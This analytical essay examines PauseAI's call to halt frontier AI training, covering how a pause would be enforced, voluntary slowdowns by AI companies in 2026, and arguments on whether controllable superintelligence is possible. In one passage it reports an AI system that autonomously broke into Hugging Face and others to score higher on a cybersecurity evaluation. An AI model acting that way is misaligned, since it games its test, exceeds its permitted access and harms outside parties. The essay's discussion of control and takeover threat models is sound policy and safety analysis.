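PauseAI's proposed ban on training on copyrighted material addresses the second complaint and has no end date. PauseAI says the ban would help with copyright problems, slow the growth of inequality, and slow progress toward superintelligence. Only the last reason would cease to apply once people knew how to build a superintelligence safely, so a developer with a perfect safety proof would still need to license its training data or use only material free of copyright.

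Voters could legitimately act on any of these objections through the democratic half of the condition. If most people would rather keep their jobs than have a safe AGI, a democratic body should be able to reject the AGI. PauseAI would have little basis for objecting, since it wants countries to be able to veto even a safe system. But meeting the safety condition might then not end a pause, and the outcome would depend partly on whom the movement had recruited and what it had told them.

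PauseAI Global is aware of some of this. Da Rui and Fournes list being seen as Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, among the main ways the movement could fail. They watch for supporters who describe themselves in anti-technology terms as a warning sign. They think the damage could be reversed, but only slowly, and they recommend keeping the message disciplined and positive. The Australian director says that when politicians or journalists bring up data centers, his chapter sticks to the facts and steers the conversation back to extinction.

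Not every chapter seems to do the same. Someone who attended the February 2026 march in London complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction, and had noticed the same omission in British campaigns to contact members of Parliament. The participant supports PauseAI's work and acknowledged that its core documents mention an existential threat. Campaigning on more familiar worries probably brings in more people, but recruits who have never heard the argument about extinction cannot know what danger a proof of safety is meant to rule out.

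Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, came out of PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they were pushing for illegal civil disobedience. PauseAI US gave the same account in November 2025, after a threat led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices, as WIRED reported. It said its leaders had not allowed the two men to do things like chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. Stop AI's statement about the threat described its goal as "a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence" and ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." The founders may also have disagreed with PauseAI about permanence, but PauseAI does not give that as the reason they left.

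### What a long pause would need

For the first few years, governments could enforce a pause mainly by tracking chips and large data centers. PauseAI thinks non-state groups could not secretly gather enough resources to train an AGI until at least a decade after big technology companies could. After that, inspectors would have to look for much smaller projects, because training keeps getting cheaper.

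Better chips are one reason. PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose's argument about accumulated hardware gains. Belrose wrote that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause.

Suppose a dangerous training run costs $100 million when the pause begins. Better chips alone would cut its cost to about $6 million after ten years and $390,000 after twenty. It would take almost 36 years to reach $5,000, in the range where PauseAI expects tracking to stop working. Better algorithms could shorten that time greatly. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision, the computing needed for a given performance halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. If both trends applied, the run would cost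 $5,000 in a little over eight years.

Eight years is probably too pessimistic, because researchers would find fewer improvements if they couldn't test them on large models or expect to sell the results. But the calculation shows that a long pause would depend more on controlling ideas than on controlling chips, and ideas are much harder to control.

Better chips and better algorithms would also weaken a treaty in different ways. If the treaty limits training runs to 10^25 operations, better chips would make a larger run cheaper and easier to hide, but it would still be illegal. A better algorithm would let a developer train a more capable model within the limit, so inspectors could find every data center and still miss a dangerous model.

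PauseAI would consider limits on hardware, including quantum computers and photonic chips, which calculate with light. Weather forecasters and engineers who simulate car crashes use many of the same chips as AI developers, so they would also have to wait for better ones. Governments could try to exempt ordinary computing, but much of what makes a chip good for training AI also makes it good for other heavy calculation.

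PauseAI's main example of a published algorithm is the Transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. PauseAI credits it with enabling virtually all recent progress. The group also worries about methods for spreading a training run over many sites, which would make the run harder to find, and about improvements at runtime, when a finished model is in use. Runtime improvements are a particular problem for a pause on training because if companies found ways to get much more out of their existing models, AI could become more dangerous without anyone starting a forbidden run.

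In its 2024 and 2025 proposals, PauseAI said governments could ban such publications the way they ban illegal pornography. The comparison is poor because a moderator can usually recognize an illegal image, while a paper on making chatbots cheaper to run might look like routine engineering until its importance becomes clear years later. PauseAI's April 2026 comparison with biosecurity is better, since biologists sometimes withhold the details of dangerous experiments, although they can usually identify those experiments in advance.

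Other supporters of a treaty have faced the same difficulty. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, drew on MIRI's work to outline a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research. He acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify, particularly where inspectors had to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

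If chips kept improving during a ten-year pause, a company with the same budget could train with 16 times as much computing the day the pause ended. Under PauseAI's permit system, an agency could spread out this increase by limiting each new training run to twice the computing of the largest previous run and approving one such step every six months. A 16-fold increase would then take two years, and a 256-fold increase would take four. These steps would not work for advances in algorithms, because a developer that had quietly collected them could make a much larger jump within the permitted computing.

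Some controls would probably have to continue after the pause ended. Suppose researchers find a safe way to build a superintelligence in 2050, when anyone can train an unsafe one at home for a few thousand dollars. Governments could let responsible developers resume, but they would still have to stop everyone else from ignoring the safe method. They would need to keep limiting chips and publications for as long as unsafe training stayed cheap, unless the safe systems could reliably defend people against the unsafe ones. The pause could therefore end for companies that applied for permits, while most of its enforcement continued indefinitely.

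If researchers cannot make enough progress on alignment during the pause, even with approved training runs, PauseAI suggests trying to increase human intelligence with other technologies. If that meant genetics, the children would have to be born, grow up and train as scientists before they could help, which would take at least 25 years. A pause that long would be hard to call temporary in the ordinary sense.

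### Slowdowns that companies can end themselves

AI companies announced several slowdowns in 2026. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its model training because of a security breach. An AI system, acting autonomously to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, among others. Altman called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt to new capabilities.

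Anthropic had temporarily changed its own pace by the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He objected to "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and wanted companies to use the extra time to add serious controls, which he thought were still missing.

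On November 30, Amodei announced a longer delay (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

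In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic delayed training the next generation because it decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" first. This resembles PauseAI's condition in that a developer waits until it has met a standard, but Anthropic chose the standard itself, will judge whether it has met it, and can start training without outside permission. Anthropic could also extend the delay, but the passage gives a month in which training is to resume and no test that the company would have to pass first.

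Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. A six-month delay would put it well behind, and by then its competitors could have trained the kind of model it was being careful about. One company can therefore pause only briefly without falling behind, even if its leaders sincerely want a longer pause.

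PauseAI agrees with this part of the argument. In April 2026, it wrote that it did not expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage with a long pause unless others paused too. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. It said the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think this was a genuine call to slow down and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

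The November delay is some evidence against Giansiracusa's view, because it took up time and staff that Anthropic could have used to compete. It also gave the company's engineers time to fix known weaknesses, which is useful even to people who want a much longer pause. But a company can plan around a six-week delay, and Anthropic can begin training in January even if outside experts think its alignment methods have not improved since November.

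## Whether safe AGI is possible at all

PauseAI wrote in its October 2024 proposal that the problem of aligning superintelligent systems "may be unsolvable", and that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". This follows from its condition for ending the pause, which allows training to resume only when somebody can guarantee safety.

The same rule could therefore produce a temporary pause or a permanent one, and for a long time the two would look the same. An inspector visiting a data center in the tenth year would enforce the same limits either way, because no developer would have a guarantee to show. Preparations for the next ten years would differ, though. A government that expected a solution would pay for research and train people to assess it, while one that expected none might close the research program and spend the money on enforcement.

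PauseAI does not explain how anyone would find out that alignment is unsolvable. A mathematician might prove it, but decades of failure would be weaker evidence, since people failed to build flying machines for centuries before they succeeded. PauseAI's rule does not require anyone to find out, because the pause continues until someone solves alignment.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

People who call safe AGI impossible may be making any of these claims:

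- Nobody can prove that an AGI is safe, even if it is.
- Nobody can make an AGI safe, because any system that capable will sooner or later do terrible harm.
- Nobody can make an AGI safe in time, because somebody will build a dangerous one first.

A system can be safe without a proof, just as a person can stay honest all her life although nobody could have proved in advance that she would. The first claim alone would make the pause permanent if the treaty required a literal proof, but it would leave open whether the pause could end if the treaty required only a very low risk.

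A pause is supposed to make the third claim false. If a safe method would take 60 years to find and companies would otherwise build a superintelligence in three, only a pause could give researchers enough time. They would then have until governments could no longer enforce the treaty.

Claims that alignment is possible are also ambiguous. *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* defines "solvable in principle" to mean that a solution exists in some possible world, whether or not humans can find it. Even if alignment is solvable in this sense, the pause could last forever.

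Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for years that people cannot fully control advanced AI. His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on two meanings of "impossible". The word can mean that somebody has proved from stated axioms that something can't be done, or only "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said he had always used it in the second, weaker sense. Yampolskiy wants to establish that full control is impossible in the stronger sense.

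### What the theorems rule out

The formal results are mostly about what can be proved. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any algorithm that can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary computer program's behavior has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. The theorem applies to safety because some programs are safe and others are not.

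A perfect safety checker cannot exist because it could be used to determine whether any program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it. For any program M, one could write a new program that runs M in isolation and launches a missile if M finishes. The new program is unsafe exactly when M finishes, so a perfect check of its safety would reveal whether M finishes.

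An agency would not need a perfect checker, however. It could approve the programs it could verify and refuse the rest, including some safe ones. Melo and colleagues point out that developers can construct infinitely many provably aligned AIs by combining operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every system to halt after a finite number of steps. This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, but it does not establish that any AI built this way would be capable enough to count as an AGI.

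Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that none could be. The argument has four steps:

1. A genuine AGI can carry out any computation and can keep rewriting itself without limit.
2. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can verify that such systems are safe.
3. Even if people verified one version, no general procedure could determine whether its next change to itself would keep it safe, because that is the same problem one level up.
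4. A second AI able to supervise the first would itself be an AGI, so it would need a supervisor too.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behavior has stopped evolving, and that such a system is narrow and no longer general.

Much of the argument depends on the definition in its first step. An AI that matched people at chemistry, law and programming but could not alter its own parameters would be narrow by Gumbau Mezquita's definition. Almost everyone else would call it an AGI, and it would count as a general system under PauseAI's thresholds. The argument also does not rule out people verifying one fixed system at one moment. It is therefore a better reason to forbid unlimited self-modification than to give up on safe AGI.

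The third step has the same weakness as the argument from Rice's theorem. It concerns every possible change, but engineers could build a system that accepts only changes proven safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts methods like this as sacrifices because they give up some generality, speed or exactness. But people willing to stop training altogether have already accepted a much larger sacrifice.

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) contains an earlier version of the fourth step, an infinite regress in which every verifier needs another verifier to check it. Proofs shorten the regress greatly, because it then ends at a simple proof checker that people have to trust.

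Real computers have finite memories, so in principle an inspector could check one by going through every state it can be in. This isn't feasible in practice, because a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results of this sort, including one that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take impossibly long on the hardest cases.

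Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Developers now choose designs that are easy to train, but they could choose ones that are easy to check, and a long pause might give them a reason to do so.

### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy's broader case does not depend on computability alone. It combines limits on explaining, predicting and controlling an AI more intelligent than people.

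*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining some of an intelligent system's decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. A complete account of a decision by a model with a trillion parameters might involve all trillion numbers, which nobody could follow. Any summary short enough to read would leave something out. This is probably true, but inspectors only need to know that whatever the summary omits cannot hide a danger. That is difficult, but it requires less than a complete explanation.

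*On Controllability of AI* reproduces Yampolskiy's short proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict it.

At most, this proves that nobody can predict all of its decisions. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict that he will win and that he will never move a bishop along a row. Safety requires predictions like the last one, about what will never happen. Yampolskiy himself writes that unpredictability does not rule out statistical predictions better than chance.

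He illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without an order, because it predicts that a workout would do her good.

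The more the car relies on its own judgment, the less the passenger controls it. But people who keep full control can give foolish or malicious orders. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can have control or safety but not both. He treats every loss of control as equally serious. The car on the shoulder chose where to stop, but the passenger could still tell it to drive on. The danger of malicious orders is a reason for strong democratic control over who may give them, which PauseAI requires separately.

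Yampolskiy examines only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because anyone who solved that could also handle easier cases. But even if the worst case were impossible to control, easier ones might not be. He accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between to future work. An AGI about as capable as a human expert would be one of them.

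He also requires complete safety, because he thinks partial safety is meaningless when humanity's survival is at stake. If a treaty instead allowed a one-in-a-million risk, his arguments would not show that developers could never meet that limit.

He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before investing in a solution, and that nobody has rigorously shown that people can control a superintelligence even in principle. This argument about the burden of proof is his most useful one for a pause, because it supports PauseAI's rule without requiring proof that control is impossible.

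### The argument from machine evolution

Under Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen's theory of substrate needs convergence, even a superintelligence that starts out aligned would eventually destroy all biological life. The substrate is the physical material a system is made of, which for today's AI is mostly silicon.

Will Petillo, whom PauseAI listed in 2025 as its Onboarding Team Lead, wrote a widely discussed summary of the argument, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Ellen helped check it for accuracy. Petillo wrote that he was "not personally weighing in" on whether the argument was true, though he had become less skeptical as he came to understand it. He thought it deserved attention and aimed only to show that it was plausible. The post is therefore not evidence that Petillo, let alone PauseAI, believes safe AGI is impossible.

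He presents the argument in nine steps:

1. No system can completely sense, model and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. Because of those effects, some parts of the system will start to promote their own growth more than it intended.
4. Evolution favors the parts that promote growth over those that serve the original goals.
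5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs will therefore gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines will outcompete living things.
9. The superintelligence will therefore keep expanding until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever values people gave it at the start.

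For the seventh step, Petillo points out that making silicon wafers takes heat and chemicals that would kill a person. For the third and sixth, he uses the example of cancer, in which the immune system suppresses most cells that start to grow out of control, but a few resist and may kill the body. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would control its parts better than an immune system does.

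Commenters on both sides agreed that the fifth step is the crux. Petillo did not try to prove it, but he gave an intuition for it. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the random movements of its atoms average out, whereas the paths of three bodies orbiting each other are hard to predict because small errors grow exponentially. If the world as a whole is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligence could not keep track of what it was causing.

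In the discussion under *What if alignment is not enough*, one reader objected that small errors don't have to add up to a disaster, because engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. A superintelligence could also keep some of its abilities in reserve and devote more resources to backups. Building such protections takes intelligence, so the reader expected a superintelligence to be better at it than people are.

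A defender of the theory replied that error correction works well for individual bits and in aircraft whose software rarely changes, but that an AGI would keep learning. Another cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight because several small lapses had combined. That example also supports the other side, because regulators grounded similar planes and had their bolts inspected, which kept the error from spreading. For the theory to be right, harmful changes would have to both escape correction and multiply.

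Another objection was that almost anything that can happen will happen eventually, so it matters whether that takes a century or a billion years. Petillo answered that the theory does not assume infinite time. But he gave no rate, and without one a government can't compare this danger with the others it faces.

A third reader compared an aligned superintelligence to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf at the next full moon. If he loved his neighbors, he would make sure he could not hurt them. Likewise, an AI that cared about people could shut itself down if it discovered that it would drift. A defender of the theory answered that the AI might have other goals, or might never have been aligned. But the theory is supposed to show that an AI goes wrong even if it starts out aligned, so this reply gives up part of what made the theory interesting.

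The theory also covers only some AI systems. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction on the Alignment Forum, applies it to those comprehensive enough to form self-sufficient machine ecosystems, though it concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it. An AGI that depended on people for its chips and electricity would not be self-sufficient. A treaty could therefore allow some AGIs but forbid machines to run the mines, factories and power stations they would need to reproduce themselves. The theory's supporters could fairly answer that companies would automate these facilities one by one, since each step would save money.

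Even *The Control Problem*, one of the essays Petillo summarizes, grants that, going by history, the problem "could turn out solvable", though extremely hard. It also recalls that the mathematician David Hilbert declared "We must know. We will know!" when Kurt Gödel had already constructed the theorem that ended Hilbert's program, which shows that confidence in a solution is not evidence that one exists.

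### The case that alignment is hard but solvable

Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in AI safety, but mostly because he doubts there is enough time to solve the problem. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that the known problems seem "of limited complexity and non-magical". He would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on them and no penalty for failing. He also warns against declaring safe AI impossible without studying the problem closely. Such a claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, and a single success would refute it.

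A pause could provide some of those 200 years. It would do less to reduce the penalty for failure, because somebody would eventually have to turn on the first superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks that people can usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. Early failures are therefore weak evidence that alignment can't be done. He adds that proving alignment impossible would also help, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and a proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to. Such a proof might do more than anything else to help a pause treaty, provided governments understood and believed it.

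In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that a problem can be solvable but not yet solved, and that people have to keep doing the work. The same article reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that the existential risk from misalignment depends strongly on how hard people try, and could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

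A 7% risk, his figure, might be a great improvement, but no developer could present it as a guarantee of safety, and it would mean 560 million expected deaths among eight billion people. A researcher could therefore consider alignment largely solvable and still expect PauseAI's condition to keep every superintelligence illegal for a very long time.

According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, cofounder and chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, worries that AI companies could build a full superintelligence in the next two or three years. In his view, their plans for aligning it may succeed, but nobody has compelling evidence that those plans will still work once systems pass from human-level to superhuman ability. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* describes temporary pauses near especially dangerous training runs, which would let companies move resources from capabilities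 to safety, and longer pauses that countries would coordinate. Irving thinks fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially.

### Leaders who leave the question open

In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, argued for a pause but doubted that anyone could meet its strictest condition, that AI be "provably safe" in the mathematical sense. The host, Spencer Greenberg, asked how an AI that finds flaws in software could meet this condition, since one user could use it to repair a program and another to break into it. Meindertsma agreed that this was a strong argument. He said he was "not convinced" that anyone could build a provably safe AI, had no idea how to do it, and did not know exactly how to define one.

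Greenberg also raised the example of flashlights, which are not provably safe either, because one person can hit another with them. Meindertsma did not know what the standard should be, but expected mathematicians and safety experts to come up with a good one. He said that before pressing "play" again, people should at least agree that they could continue "to some degree, safely enough", and agree on who would own and control the result. This condition is much weaker than proof, which suggests that he never intended to keep the pause going forever by demanding an impossible proof.

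His main argument was that people who don't know whether safe AGI is possible should choose a pause, because they can reverse a pause but not the creation of a superhuman intelligence. That difference is real, but a pause also causes irreversible losses. If a safe AI would have cured a disease in 2040, lifting the pause in 2060 would not bring back the people who died of it in between. The argument works only if the danger of continuing is large compared with those losses, which PauseAI believes it is.

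Elmore has been equally open about not knowing whether safe AGI is possible. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said people might discover that superintelligence is "just never going to be safe in advance", and might then work on never developing it. When people ask her how she would end a pause, she answers that it would be nice to know, but that AI companies owe everyone else a reasonable guarantee and campaigners do not owe the companies any criteria.

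She said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that if 50 years of pause brought no progress, it would be clearer that humanity should stop altogether. She prefers to call her position "pause", although she once told the blogger Scott Alexander to list her under "stop" in his classification of views. She would still end her campaign if somebody solved safety, and she hopes a pause will one day lead to safe AGI.

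Elmore told the Future of Life Institute about another way a pause could end. She would feel much better about going ahead if humanity had spent perhaps a century trying everything and a truly representative worldwide vote then decided to take the risk. PauseAI's proposal does not allow for this, because a vote does not guarantee safety. Elmore seems willing to accept democratic consent in place of some of the proof of safety, but only after people have exhausted the alternatives.

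*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't ask for proof either. It calls such a proof probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the real world works. Its example is the rowhammer attack, in which a program rapidly changes two rows of computer memory and disturbs the row between them without touching it. A proof based on the circuit diagram would have wrongly shown this to be impossible. The page accepts justified risks but calls for a stop because it expects disaster by default.

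All of these people can support a pause without settling whether safe AGI is possible, but the answer affects what people should do after training halts. Petillo writes in his summary that if safety is hard but achievable, people should look for solutions and perhaps slow development to gain time. If it is impossible or unreasonably difficult, he writes, they should concentrate on stopping progress toward superintelligence altogether.

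### What years without success would show

An example with invented numbers shows how long people with different beliefs could support the same pause. Suppose safe AGI is possible with probability p. If it is possible, researchers have a 5% chance of achieving it each year, and the pause ends as soon as they do. If it is impossible, the pause never ends. The probability that the pause still stands after n years is then

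(1 − p) + p × 0.95^n.

The first term is the probability that safe AGI is impossible, and the second is the probability that it is possible but nobody has built it after n years. Dividing the second term by the sum of both gives the probability that safe AGI is possible, given n years of failure.

| Starting belief that safe AGI is possible | Chance the pause still stands after 20 years | Belief after 20 years of failure | Belief after 50 years of failure |
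|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

After 20 years, the optimist would still think safe AGI was probably possible, and would reasonably want to continue the research. She would put the odds at even after about 27 years. After Elmore's 50 years, she would be nearly as doubtful as the pessimist was at the start.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 5% yearly chance of success. If the chance were only 1%, perhaps because researchers had little money or could not run experiments, 50 years of failure would lower the optimist's belief only from 0.8 to about 0.71. Failure is informative only when people have tried hard, so a government that stopped funding alignment research would be wrong to cite the lack of results as proof that safe AGI is impossible.

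The example also assumes that everyone would recognize a success, that democratic control would be ready by then, and that the pause would last that long. If the treaty collapsed after 15 years, neither the optimist nor the pessimist could run the test.

### How these beliefs would shape a pause

The clearest disagreement so far is over alignment research. At PauseCon 2026, a volunteer conference in Washington, PauseAI US told participants that it cautiously supports some technical safety work. One participant, who works at MIRI but attended in a personal capacity, later suggested two reasons for the caution: some work that researchers call safety mainly makes AI more capable, and some depends so much on AI companies for computing power and access to models that the companies can influence it.

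A critic replied online that this caution was "insane". The critic argued that many researchers see no existential risk and will build AGI whatever anyone else does, and that better hardware makes their job easier every year. Worried people who avoided alignment research could therefore delay AGI only slightly, and would give up the chance to make it safe. The participant from MIRI agreed that much of the research was worthwhile, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), even though it might help companies train more capable models. But the participant opposed work on automating AI research, and doubted that even far more money would solve alignment in time at the present pace.

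The critic's argument is strong while companies are racing, but less so under a treaty. If governments had stopped large training runs everywhere, nobody could immediately use a discovery that made AI more capable to train a bigger model, so alignment research would be safer. That research would also be the only way to meet the safety half of the condition. However, people who believe safe AGI is impossible would see little benefit in the research, and would worry that each useful discovery made the treaty easier to break.

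Elmore would exempt safety research from the pause, but she wants people to try every approach that does not require building new models. She objects to the common practice of training a more capable model and then testing it for dangers, because the developer builds the model before knowing whether it is safe. She would rather see theoretical work and a search for safer designs, with the kind of funding and attention the Manhattan Project received.

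Whether to exempt experiments as well depends partly on how likely they are to help. Suppose supervised training runs would raise the yearly chance of success from 1% to 5%, if safe AGI is possible. The chance of success within 20 years would then rise from about 15% to 51% for the optimist in the example, and from about 4% to 13% for the pessimist. If the experiments carried some risk of disaster, the optimist might accept it for a gain of 37 percentage points, while the pessimist might well refuse it for a gain of nine.

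PauseAI does not say how often its agency would meet to discuss safety research, or whether those meetings could end the pause. An optimist would want regular reviews so that a solution did not sit unused, while a pessimist would expect most approvals to be mistakes. Suppose a yearly review recognizes a true solution 90% of the time and has a 2% chance of approving something unsafe in a year without one. In the first year, an approval would be correct about 65% of the time by the optimist's estimate but only about 31% by the pessimist's, so they could reasonably disagree about whether to trust the same report.

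The two sides would also want different treaties. An optimist could accept a pause "until" developers can guarantee safety, with the tests in an annex that the agency can update. Somebody convinced by Landry and Ellen would want a prohibition that governments could lift only by negotiating a new treaty. PauseAI avoided that choice in its public statement by dropping "temporary" but keeping "until". A treaty that banned training above a limit unless the developer had a safety guarantee would suit both sides, because they would not have to agree on whether anyone would ever qualify.

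Optimists should take Großmann's criticism of MIRI seriously. He objects that it wants to stop AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem, as if people could solve it once and then safely carry on. Individually aligned systems can still cause harm together, and AI can gradually change the values by which people judge it. A guarantee that was sound when the agency approved a system might not hold ten years later, when millions of copies were working with each other.

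Großmann also warns that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay protective measures people already need. A treaty can allow for this by making permits expire. Every few years, the developer of an approved system would have to show that it was still safe, given how people were using it and which other AIs it interacted with. The agency could withdraw the permit if the evidence no longer supported that.
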